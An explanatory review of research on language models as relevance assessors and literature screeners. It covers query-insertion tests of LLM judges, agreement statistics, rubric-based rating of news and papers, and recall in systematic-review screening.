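To isolate the cause, the researchers inserted the query into passages of 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of these nonsense passages. Longer prompts made this less common. They also inserted queries into real passages that both GPT-4 and the assessors had judged irrelevant. GPT-4 often raised its grade for these, but usually only to "related".

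GPT-4o was much harder to fool. It gave every nonsense passage the lowest grade, and inserting the query into real irrelevant passages raised its average grade by only 0.16 points, compared with 1.39 points for Command-R. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released about a year apart, suggests that current models may not have this weakness to the same degree.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* repeated the test with its small models and three kinds of inserted sentence. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first said that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives, which answers the question without using its words. The second used the words "goldfish" and "grow" but was about word grouping. The third was the query itself.

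Gemma gave the top grade to most of the irrelevant passages once they contained the query, but Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Qwen also mostly ignored the meaningless sentence containing the query's words. When the inserted sentence answered the question, the models usually gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. The researchers interpret this as the models failing to recognise relevance when the words don't match the query's. But TREC's grade 2 is meant for passages whose answer is unclear or hidden among other material. That roughly fits an irrelevant passage with a single useful sentence at the start, so only the 1s look like mistakes.

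The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. Switching between the active and passive voice made little difference to the grades, but shortening a passage lowered its grade. Lengthening raised low grades and sometimes lowered high ones. The effect of lengthening could be partly chance, because a passage with an unusually low or high grade tends to get a more average one when a model grades a new version.

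Among irrelevant Wikipedia articles, *LLMs as Assessors* found only a weak rank correlation (0.26 to 0.28) between a standard measure of how well an article matched the query's words and Llama 3.1 8B's estimate of its relevance. The researchers say this contradicts Alaofi and colleagues. However, they looked only at articles near the top of a combined ranking from many search systems. Nearly all of those probably matched the query's words well, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Alaofi and colleagues tested the effect more directly by inserting the query's words.

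### Why weak search systems gain the most

A lenient judge raises a weak search system's score more than a strong one's, because the weak system returns more irrelevant passages that the judge might accept. Suppose two systems each return ten passages, of which eight are relevant for system A and four for system B. A judge that accepts all the relevant passages and a third of the irrelevant ones will count about 8.7 relevant passages for A and 6 for B, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to about 2.7.

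In their 2026 follow-up, Alaofi and colleagues found this pattern when they used the same nine models to rank all 163 systems from the two TREC tests. Most models gave the systems higher scores than the assessors did, and the weakest systems gained the most. The rankings stayed similar to the assessors', with Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.94. But the gaps between systems shrank, so most models missed some improvements that were statistically significant under human judgement. GPT-4o instead exaggerated the differences, so some were significant that weren't under human judgement.

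Systems that match keywords gained nearly twice as much as neural systems, but most of that difference may be because the keyword systems were weaker. When the researchers compared 13 keyword systems with the five neural systems of similar quality, the difference was smaller, and with GPT-4o it reversed. They don't think five systems are enough to be sure.

In the study by Otero and colleagues, GPT-4 and the human assessors graded different topics. The follow-up by Alaofi and colleagues helps with this problem by using the same topics for both. GPT-4 and the assessors disagreed about whether the gap between two systems was significant for 8% of pairs in 2021 and about 10% in 2022. When the most capable models and the assessors both found a significant gap, they always agreed on which system was better.

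### Where models are stricter than people

Models aren't always more lenient than people. At TREC in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues found that human assessors applied stricter criteria than GPT-4o, but other studies have found models rejecting too many items.

*LLMs as Assessors* used Wikipedia articles that people had judged for 120 queries in 2009 and 2010. On the 2009 queries, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90% of the relevant articles, but also 70% of the irrelevant ones near the top of the combined ranking. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 57% of the relevant articles and 19% of the irrelevant ones. A study that tested only one of these models could have concluded that models in general are far too lenient, or that they miss nearly half of the relevant articles, depending on which model it used.

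OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was also strict in one test of matching images with text in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*. An expert agreed with 83% of the matches o3 accepted, but o3 missed about a third of those the expert accepted, so it accepted only about 78 matches for every 100 the expert did. The researchers showed o3 all the candidates for a query at once, which may have let it compare them and apply a stricter standard, but they didn't test whether this made it stricter.

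The type of question may also matter. Mohtadi and Demartini looked for where four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, disagreed most with TREC's assessors. They used embeddings to group similar query-passage pairs, then measured agreement within each group. They flagged queries where a model agreed well with the assessors in one group but poorly in another, and read the ten worst from each year.

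Many of these queries asked for a definition. The models tended to accept only dictionary-style answers, while people also accepted descriptions and examples. For a query about how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, defines mechanical ventilation, the assessors accepted passages about its coverage of breathing-support machines, but the models rejected them. Some models also accepted irrelevant passages, such as ones about terminals in finance for a query about axon terminals, which are parts of nerve cells. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to reject too many passages.

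These examples suggest where to check a model's work, but they're weaker evidence that disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of query. The method picks out the largest difference between any two groups, and agreement in small groups can vary a lot by chance. The assessors may also have been wrong. One of the ten worst queries from 2019 was for the definition of an exon, and Benescu and de Jong found a correct definition that an assessor had graded as irrelevant.

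### Whether models pick out the same passages

A model and a person can both judge an article relevant, but for different reasons. *LLMs as Assessors* therefore asked models, using prompts with six examples each, to copy out the relevant parts of articles in which people had already highlighted them.

In the 2009 articles, GPT-4.1-mini selected 67% to 81% of the text that people had highlighted, and people had highlighted about 60% of what it selected. Llama 3.1 8B selected 61% to 71% of the highlighted text, and people had highlighted 51% to 56% of its selections. With one set of examples, Llama selected more than half of the article in about four cases out of five, which makes it easy to include what a person had highlighted.

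How much text a model selected depended on the examples it was given. With one set, GPT-4.1-mini selected more text than people did in 72% of the 2010 articles, but with another it selected less than people did in about half of the 2009 articles. For articles where the other two models had done badly, the researchers switched GPT-4o-mini to examples in which only a small part of the article was relevant. The share of its selected text that people had also highlighted rose from 25% to 34%. Examples can therefore make a model more selective, much as training did in the personalisation study.

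The comparison doesn't show whether the models' reasons were worse than a second person's would have been, because there is little information on how well people agreed about these highlights. The researchers also asked for the passages separately from the yes-or-no decision, so a model might have accepted an article because of one paragraph but highlighted another.

### Do models share one taste?

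Thresholds can't explain one figure in the personalisation study, the kappa of 0.597 between models. If models and people had differed only in how readily they marked facts as relevant, two models should have had a kappa of about 0.44. The five models, from five different companies, ranked the facts more alike than the three annotators did.

The models probably shared some preference that the annotators lacked, but the difference in criteria looks much smaller than a comparison of 0.597 with 0.300 suggests. If the models had only been more consistent judges of the same thing, a model should have agreed with a person more than a second person did, because the model would make fewer random errors. After allowing for thresholds, models agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other.

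Other comparisons found the same pattern. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that models grading graduate students' academic English almost always agreed more with one another than with human graders. Mohtadi and Demartini cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and colleagues that found the same for relevance judgements. In the food-systems study, ChatGPT agreed weakly with Claude and with neither researcher, a result the study attributes to mainstreaming. Models that share preferences can make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them can repeat it.

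But the stronger models in the 2024 test by Alaofi and colleagues accepted anywhere from 31% to 84% of passages, depending on the model and prompt. Asking the model to explain its grades lowered GPT-4's acceptance rate from 53% to 31% but raised GPT-4o's from 32% to 38%. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, had already found that paraphrasing a prompt could change a model's performance unpredictably.

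In the final stage of the personalisation study, people and models compared ordinary answers with answers tailored to the user. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference, people gave the tailored answers an average of 3.18, while the models' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, for example by starting with a remark about the user's interests. Such mentions made little difference to the ratings from people and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated these answers about 0.4 points lower.

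Models that mentioned facts about the user more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more in their ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned such facts in only 5% of its answers.

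## News and research selected against written criteria

In the personalisation study, people and models applied a broad definition of relevance differently, so a more detailed standard might bring their choices closer together. When one study gave editors and models detailed scoring rules for news articles, the best models' top five included four of the editors' top five. Two studies of research papers also used written criteria but found weaker agreement. None of the three tested the same assessors without the criteria, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

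### Thirty articles and four editorial values

European public broadcasters share about 2,000 news stories a day through a project called A European Perspective. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether language models could score stories on four of the project's editorial values: in-depth analysis, diversity, cross-border relevance and forward-looking content. They drew 30 articles at random and translated them into English. Of the 30 editors they invited to score the articles, 27 took part, though many skipped some. Mel and Noir gave the same articles to eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now well out of date.

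A committee of senior editors wrote the criteria in 2022 and revised them over the following years. For the study, an article could earn up to five points for each value. Under in-depth analysis, for example, it earned one point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights. The editors got short definitions and a briefing, while the models got longer definitions with examples and exclusions, such as a rule that a news agency's byline doesn't count as a specialist journalist.

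The points for diversity were less well designed. Three of the five were for different kinds of group: ethnic or linguistic minorities, disadvantaged age groups or people with disabilities, and gender or sexual minorities. Under a literal reading of the rules, a thorough report on a single minority would usually earn at most three points. The models tended to give lower diversity scores than the editors did, perhaps because the models followed the rules more literally.

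### Four out of five

Mel and Noir ranked the articles by average score and compared the top fives. They report a 75% overlap between the editors and the two best models, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Nemo, but both models' printed lists share four of five articles with the editors' list, which is 80%. The 75% is probably a mistake, since two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%, and the figures reported for the other six models match their printed lists. It could also be an average over four pairs of lists, one for each value, if three pairs shared four articles and the fourth shared three, but Mel and Noir print only one overall list per model.

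GPT-4o and two Llama models chose three of the same articles as the editors, and the other three models chose two. The average overlap for all eight models was 58%. Two random lists of five from a pool of 30 would share 0.83 articles on average, or 17%. They would share four or more only about once in 1,100 tries, so the best results are unlikely to be due to luck. But they would share at least two 18% of the time, so the three weakest models may have done no better than chance.

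The models agreed with the editors about as well as with one another. Pairs of models shared an average of 56% of their top fives. The only hint of a preference common to the models is that six of the eight chose Article 28, which wasn't in the editors' top five.

### One editor or the average of many

The editors' list came from the average of many people's scores, and individual editors scored very differently. One editor's averages ranged from 0.18 for diversity to 1.89 for in-depth analysis, while another's were above 3 for most values.

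Mel and Noir calculated how reliably the editors' average score distinguished one article from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An average of many scores can be reliable even if any two editors agree only weakly. Mel and Noir don't report how many editors each calculation included, so the last column of the table assumes ten.

| Value | Reliability of the editors' average | Implied agreement between two editors |
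|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Forward-looking content | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The editors disagreed with each other most on diversity and forward-looking content, and the models also differed more from the editors on these two values. Part of that gap probably reflects the editors' own uncertainty. Mel and Noir don't compare top fives for each value separately, so the overlap doesn't show whether models and editors would choose the same five articles for diversity alone.

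Comparing a model with the editors' average scores also raises the overlap, as in the earlier example of the noisy assessors. If any two editors' scores correlated at 0.3 and followed a bell curve, their top fives would overlap by about 30%. One editor's top five would overlap by about 41% with the top five based on the average scores of 18 colleagues, roughly the number who scored each article for diversity. Mel and Noir didn't compare single editors with the rest of the panel, so we don't know whether the models did better than another editor would have. They have published the individual scores, so other researchers could check.

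The prompts may also have fitted these articles unusually well. Mel and Noir intended to use the models' explanations of their scores to improve the prompts in later trials, but they don't say whether those trials used the same 30 articles. If so, agreement might be lower on new articles.

### Social science papers and a shared rubric

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. They rate each paper from 0 to 100 on seven written criteria, comparing it with all the serious research in the same area that they have seen in the past three years. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' ratings of 45 papers with those of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model that was given essentially the same instructions. The model read each paper in full and wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words before scoring it.

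The table shows how similarly the raters ordered the papers, measured by rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). Most papers had two human evaluators. The last column corrects for averaging their ratings, so it can be compared with the first. Klotzbücher and colleagues published the corrected figure for the overall rating, and the same formula gives the other six.

| Criterion | Two humans | GPT-5 Pro and the human average | GPT-5 Pro and one human |
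|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Overall, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. It seems to have done better on relevance to global priorities, which could happen if it applied the criterion more consistently than people did. But the figure for agreement between experts, 0.13, comes from fewer than 40 papers and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to 0.44, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

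For open science, pairs of experts who had the same written definition ranked the papers no more alike than chance would predict, so a written criterion doesn't guarantee agreement even between people.

GPT-5 Pro matched the experts' ranking of papers better than their scores, and the ranking matters more for choosing the top papers. In an earlier comparison on 40 papers, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Public Research Evaluation*, used Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts differences in how high the scores are. For relevance to global priorities, alpha was 0.34 between humans and 0.02 between GPT-5 Pro and the humans. The model's ratings were higher on average (85 against 78) and less spread out.

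The study's online Appendix A compares several models on the 33 papers that Claude Opus 4.6 also rated. After the same correction, the rank correlation with human overall ratings was 0.48 for GPT-5 Pro, 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.27 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between two humans' ratings was 0.47. Claude's ratings were 7.6 points lower than the humans' on average, while GPT-5 Pro's were 5.1 points higher.

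Klotzbücher and colleagues don't report how many top papers the raters had in common. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that about 29% of the papers in GPT-5 Pro's top tenth would also be in one expert's top tenth. The overlap between two experts would be about the same. So an overlap of less than a third at the top can be normal even when everybody uses the same rubric.

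One large disagreement suggests that a more specific instruction can help. Two experts' methods scores for a paper mapping where forests could regrow averaged 25, while GPT-5 Pro gave it 90. Both experts noticed that the paper's statistical model used land-use data from the same period it was supposed to predict. When Reinstein and colleagues asked GPT-5 Pro specifically to look for methodological weaknesses, it found the same problem. This is only one paper, and they picked it because the gap was so large.

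### Picking exceptional biomedical papers

On the website H1 Connect, invited experts recommend published biomedical papers and rate them "good", "very good" or "exceptional". In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict these choices from the papers' abstracts.

In the first test, models had to distinguish papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers in the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. With written criteria alone, GPT-5 was right about 69% of the papers. Adding six example papers with the experts' decisions raised this to as much as 72%. Recommending every paper would have scored 53%. Most of the other models were too lenient, and Llama 3.3 70B recommended 89% of the papers that no expert had recommended. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was too strict and recommended only 7.5%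 of the papers that the experts had recommended.

The second test was about the experts' top-rated papers. It used 3,000 papers, each with a rating from one expert, and a third of the ratings were "exceptional".

| Model and method | Share of papers the model rated exceptional | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, instructions only | 97% | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 48% | 44% | 63% |
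| GPT-5, same six examples each time | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on 12,000 rated papers | 33% | 53% | 53% |

DeepSeek V3.1 gave almost every paper the top rating, so it found nearly all the exceptional ones. Given six examples, GPT-5 chose about as many papers as the experts had, and half of its choices matched theirs, compared with a third expected from random choices.

Wu and colleagues chose equal numbers of papers with each rating, but experts gave an exceptional rating to only 7% of the papers with a single recommendation on H1 Connect. If GPT-5 applied the same standard to all of those papers, only about one in seven of its exceptional picks would match the expert's rating, a far smaller share than in the study's sample.

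Factors other than the models' ability may explain some of the low agreement. Each paper in the second test had only one expert rating, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the first. The abstracts also left out much of what an expert could learn from the full paper. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement, because a majority vote over ten runs barely improved the models' accuracy on average.

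The written criteria in the first test may not have matched the experts' reasons for recommending papers. The prompt told models to consider scientific rigour, replicability, data analysis and limitations. H1 Connect's experts recommend papers they find noteworthy, and a careful study is not always noteworthy. Some papers may also lack a recommendation because no expert on the site had read them.

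### Clear criteria or easy choices

Raters in the food-systems study also had written definitions, but the kappa between Claude's top papers and the researchers' was only 0.09 to 0.20. For the top fives in the news study, kappa was 0.76 for the best two models and averaged 0.49 across all eight. Written criteria alone don't explain the difference, since both studies used them. Pool size doesn't either, because kappa corrects for the higher chance overlap in a small pool.

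The mix of items is a more plausible explanation. Mel and Noir drew their articles at random, so the pool included routine news, and more than half of the editors' scores for diversity were zero. In such a pool, a few ambitious articles would stand out to almost any assessor. The food-systems team, by contrast, had already searched for relevant papers, so its raters had to choose among many reasonable candidates.

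Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-5's best kappa was about 0.43 when it separated recommended papers from the rest, but only 0.12 when it rated papers that experts had already recommended. The number of experts may also have contributed, since a paper needed at least three recommendations to count as recommended in the first test, while each rating in the second came from one person.

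Some criteria are also easier to apply than others. Counting the named sources in an article is simple, but judging whether research is original requires knowledge of earlier work. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5's answers to structured questions about papers on microbes and cancer were generally within the range of the experts' answers. When the researchers repeated some questions on two papers 30 times each, 92% of GPT-5's answers were stable. By contrast, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that GPT-4o had trouble judging the originality and significance of finance and accounting papers, and that the problem remained with GPT-5.

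Experts' past choices can also convey preferences that their written criteria leave out. In Wu and colleagues' first test, GPT-4o-mini judged 65% of the papers correctly with only the written criteria, and 84% after training on 7,625 papers labelled with the experts' choices. As in the personalisation study, some of this gain came from a stricter threshold, since the untrained model had recommended two-thirds of the papers that no expert recommended. But the trained model also had higher overall accuracy than every untrained model, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been too strict.

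## Screening studies for systematic reviews

Systematic reviews also select papers against written criteria, but they need every paper that qualifies rather than just the best ones. A review answers a question, such as whether a drug works, by combining all the sound studies that have tested it. The team searches several databases with broad terms, gets thousands of records, and then removes the irrelevant ones, a step called screening. Some language models find as many of the relevant studies as a person does, at a fraction of the cost, while others miss more than half. A model's performance also varies so much between reviews that teams have to test it on their own records instead of relying on published figures.

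### Two readers and a low bar

A review team writes its inclusion and exclusion criteria before screening begins. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) explains that standard methods call for at least two people to check each title and abstract independently. They typically reject a paper if it meets any exclusion criterion or fails any inclusion criterion. In a second round, people read the full text of the papers that pass.

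Screeners accept a paper when in doubt, because somebody will later read it and throw it out if it is irrelevant. If they reject a relevant paper, probably nobody will look at it again unless it turns up in another paper's references.

Suppose a model screens 280 papers and keeps 120, including all 40 that an expert would have chosen. This is an excellent result, because reviewers lose none of those 40 and have 160 fewer papers to read. But if the model had to choose a top list of only 40, every wrong pick would take the place of a paper the expert would have chosen. The leniency of many LLM judges therefore does much less harm in screening than in choosing a top list, while strictness does much more.

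People miss relevant studies too. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* describes a randomised trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. They used a platform run by Cochrane, an international research network known for its medical reviews. On average, one person found 87% of the relevant studies. If two people's misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only about 2% (13% of 13%). Real pairs probably miss more, because some abstracts are hard for everybody.

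*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* (2025) sets a higher standard for replacing human screening with a model: 99% recall. Several approaches exceeded 95%, but none consistently reached 99%. By these figures, a model could outperform a single screener and still have lower recall than a review team would want from a replacement.

### Reading saved and studies lost

Recall alone doesn't show how much work a model saves. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and a model with 95% recall selects the ones people will read. It keeps 190 of the relevant records and misses ten. How much people still have to read depends on how many of the 9,800 irrelevant records it also keeps.

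| Irrelevant records the model keeps | Records left to read | Reading saved | Relevant records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 680 | 93% | 10 |
| 10% | 1,170 | 88% | 10 |
| 40% | 4,110 | 59% | 10 |

Estimates of human screening time range from 30 to 89 seconds per abstract. In the middle row, the model would therefore save each screener between 74 and 218 hours. However, the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research findings on AI-assisted searching, notes that writing prompts and checking results can offset the savings.

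The effect of losing ten studies depends on which ten they are. If the model loses them at random, the average result of the remaining 190 will hardly change. But if it tends to reject studies with unusual wording, and those studies come mostly from one country or one research tradition, the review will be biased. Ten is also a small loss only because there were 200 studies. In a review of 12 trials, missing one could change the conclusion.

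### Fifteen models on 24 software engineering reviews

In October 2026, Huotala and colleagues published a test of whether newer models screen papers better than older ones. Their full dataset holds 34,528 papers from 24 published software engineering reviews, and they used the original authors' decisions as the reference judgements. To save money, they compared most of the newer models on a sample of 1,726 papers. The seven older models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the eight newer ones included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

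Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no decisions. It is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they match no better than chance, and −1 when they are exact opposites. Let TP be the number of relevant papers a model accepts, FN the relevant ones it rejects, FP the irrelevant ones it accepts and TN the irrelevant ones it rejects. Then:

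MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

When the model and the people accept the same number of papers, MCC equals Cohen's kappa.

| Results on the sample | Seven older models | Eight newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, average over the 24 reviews | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| MCC, all papers pooled | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Precision, all papers pooled | 58% | 64% |
| Relevant papers missed, all papers pooled | 49% | 59% |

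The newer models scored slightly higher when all reviews were weighted equally, but slightly lower when all papers were. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average over the reviews, 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.46.

The last row matters more for screening. The newer models missed more of the relevant papers because they were stricter. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 75% of the papers it accepted, but it accepted only about half as many as the reviews' authors did.

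MCC can hide this difference because it doesn't penalize a missed study more than a wrongly accepted one. If 100 of 1,000 papers are relevant, a model that finds 50 of them and wrongly accepts 50 others has an MCC of 0.44, while one that finds 90 and wrongly accepts 200 has an MCC of 0.45. A review team would much prefer the second model because it finds 40 more relevant papers and adds only 150 more irrelevant ones to read.

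Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress in screening has "largely stalled". Their results support this for models that set their own threshold under a single general prompt, but don't show whether the newer models rank papers by relevance better than older ones. One could test this by setting every model's threshold to reach 95% recall and comparing how many papers people would still have to read. The researchers plan to work with such thresholds. They ran six of the eight newer models at low reasoning effort, so they describe those results as a lower bound.

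The choice of review mattered more than the choice of model. The nine models tested on the full dataset missed an average of 18% of the relevant papers in the easiest review and 85% in the hardest. Some of this difference may come from the reference judgements. Two of the reviews list only accepted papers, so they can't be a complete record of ordinary abstract screening. In some reviews, the reviewers may also have used information that wasn't in the abstracts. Huotala and colleagues accept that some labels are probably wrong but doubt that this explains the models' limited performance.

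### What an AC1 of 0.83 means

Huotala and colleagues also measured how far the models agreed with one another, using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but calculates it differently. If two assessors accept an average share p of the papers, the expected chance agreement is 1 − [p² + (1 − p)²] under AC1 and roughly p² + (1 − p)² under kappa. When nearly all papers are irrelevant, it is therefore very low under AC1 and high under kappa.

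The researchers chose AC1 because kappa can fall sharply when almost every decision is the same, but in that situation AC1 can be high even when the models accept different papers. Suppose two models each accept two papers out of 100 and have none in common. They agree on the 96 papers that both reject, which gives an AC1 of 0.96 and a kappa of −0.02. The 0.96 would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the models find the same relevant papers.

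AC1 averaged 0.830 between pairs of the nine models (seven older and two newer) on the sample. The models accepted about 18% of the papers on average, and at that rate an AC1 of 0.83 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60. This is moderately close agreement, similar to the 0.597 between models that judged facts about chatbot users. At this level, a typical model would accept about two-thirds of the papers that another model accepted.

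The models' kappa with the reviews' authors, calculated from the published accuracy figures, was only about 0.43. So the models agreed more with one another than with people, as in several earlier comparisons. Huotala and colleagues point out that this limits the benefit of combining models.

### Rewriting the criteria

Unclear criteria could explain some of the missed papers, so Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven reviews on which the models had done badly. They spelled out abbreviations, split long rules into shorter ones and replaced negative wording. They also removed rules that nobody could apply from an abstract, such as those about publication year.

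The new criteria helped modestly. Of the 107 relevant papers from these reviews in the sample, the eight newer models missed an average of 95 before the change and 89 after it. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 95 missed papers to 74, but average MCC across the models barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11.

Clearer wording sometimes increased agreement between the models even though they still missed most of the relevant papers. One review, about minimum viable products (bare-bones first versions of a product), had an inclusion rule that began "Do not mainly comprise". After the researchers rewrote it as a plainly worded exclusion rule, agreement between the models on that rule rose from an AC1 of 0.14 to 0.75, but the share of the review's relevant papers they found rose only from 1% to 9%. Agreement between models is therefore not a reliable sign that a team's criteria are good.

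### A panel of models and 8,323 papers

A study of a single review had much better results. Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, tested 13 models on papers they had already screened for a survey of how people explore networks in virtual and augmented reality. Of the 8,323 papers, 88 were relevant. They combined models into a panel that rejected a paper only if every model on it did.

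| Model or panel | Relevant papers missed, of 88 | Irrelevant papers accepted, of 8,235 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 140 |
| Panel of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 166 |
| Panel of five commercial models | 0 | 183 |
| Panel of all 13 models | 0 | 653 |

With the best panel, people would have had to read only 254 papers, 3% of the total, to find all 88 relevant ones. Joos and colleagues picked the panel's three models after seeing the results, so the count of 166 false inclusions is probably slightly lower than it would be for a panel chosen in advance. The perfect recall depends less on that choice, since the two larger panels also missed nothing. But three small open-weight models together missed six relevant papers.

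The study also reports that the method made fewer errors than single human annotators, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because Joos and colleagues didn't measure how often one person made mistakes on these papers. They used general human error rates of 0.5% to 9%, taken from methods for assessing industrial safety. The best panel misclassified 2% of the papers, which is inside that range. A program that rejected everything would have misclassified only 1.1%, because so few papers were relevant. The 87% recall of single screeners in the randomised trial is a better comparison, and the panel's recall was higher, though on a different topic.

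Several differences could explain why these models did so much better than those in the software engineering test. Papers had to meet two fairly clear conditions, involving both network diagrams and immersive technology. Joos and colleagues wrote a prompt for this one review, with examples and exceptions, and tried several versions on the same papers. Huotala and colleagues used one general prompt with the criteria from 24 reviews. A team that prepares its prompt carefully may come closer to the better result, but one review is not enough evidence to tell.

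The prompt can also change how strictly a model screens papers. When Joos and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to discard unclear cases, it missed 16 relevant papers and accepted 98 irrelevant ones. Telling it to include unclear cases reduced the misses to eight but raised the false inclusions to 176. When the prompt explained that people would check every accepted paper but no rejected one, the model missed six relevant papers and accepted 215 irrelevant ones. With the most lenient prompt, it missed none but accepted 3,956 irrelevant papers, almost half of all the papers screened.

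### The search with 200,000 records

A larger test followed in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *AI screens 200,000 medical papers for pennies* (2026), Dobin and colleagues built a system called ScreenAgent and used it to screen 201,064 records for a review of economic policy and suicide prevention. The screening cost $855.91, or 0.43 cents per record, and left about 1,200 records (0.6%) for people to check. One person screening all 201,064 records at 89 seconds each would have needed nearly 5,000 hours.

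ScreenAgent found 43 of the 44 eligible studies in the researchers' own validation test, a recall of 97.7%. With only 44 studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 99.9%. On two published reviews, its recall was 95.9% and 97.4%. Its agreement with human screeners (kappa 0.75) was higher than the screeners' agreement with each other (kappa 0.64). Many studies of models don't report agreement between humans, so this comparison is valuable.

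Recall counts only the eligible studies that ScreenAgent or the people identified, so a study they both missed wouldn't be among the 44. A second, more thorough model checked the first model's results, and people made the final decisions, so the figures describe this whole process rather than a single prompt.

### Auditing the rejected records

A team that uses a model as a filter can check a random sample of the records it rejected. If they read 300 and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the rejected records are relevant. If the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Among 10,000 rejected records, about 100 could therefore still be relevant. When a sample contains no relevant records, the 95% upper limit on the share is roughly three divided by the sample size.

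In the earlier example, the filter kept 190 relevant records and rejected 8,830 records. If an audit of 300 rejected records found no relevant ones, the rejected pile could still contain up to 88, so the filter's recall could be as low as 68%. Even if the filter had rejected 50 of the 200 relevant records, an audit of this size would find none of them about 18% of the time.

Larger audits soon use up the time the model saved. Suppose ten relevant records remain among the 8,830. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to read about 2,300, or a quarter of them. The auditor can also miss relevant records, so finding none is even less reassuring.

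Reading the rejected records with the most uncertain model predictions usually finds more wrongly rejected studies than reading a random sample. But it can't by itself show how many are left, because these borderline records aren't typical of the rest.

Another check is a pilot, in which people screen some records before they see the model's decisions. How precisely a pilot measures recall depends on the number of relevant records in it, not its total size. If 500 records contain ten relevant ones and the model finds all ten, its true recall could still be as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the model would have to find 59 relevant records without missing any. When 2% of records are relevant, people would need to screen about 3,000 records to find that many. Joos and colleagues' panel found all 88 relevant papers, which by the same calculation implies a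 recall of at least 97%. However, this calculation ignores that they chose the panel and the prompt using the same papers.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Reviewers can also use two separate lists to estimate how many relevant papers are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

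In the physics study, the experts listed 194 papers, and 137 of the papers from ChatGPT Deep Research were either on the experts' lists or relevant in the experts' view. Eighteen papers were on both sides' lists. The model therefore found 18 of the experts' 194, or 9.3%. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, its 137 are 9.3% of the total:

194 × 137 / 18 ≈ 1,480

The two sides together found 313 different papers, so nearly 1,170 would still be missing across eight projects. Chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain because the overlap was only 18 papers. A rough 95% range runs from about 940 to 2,500.

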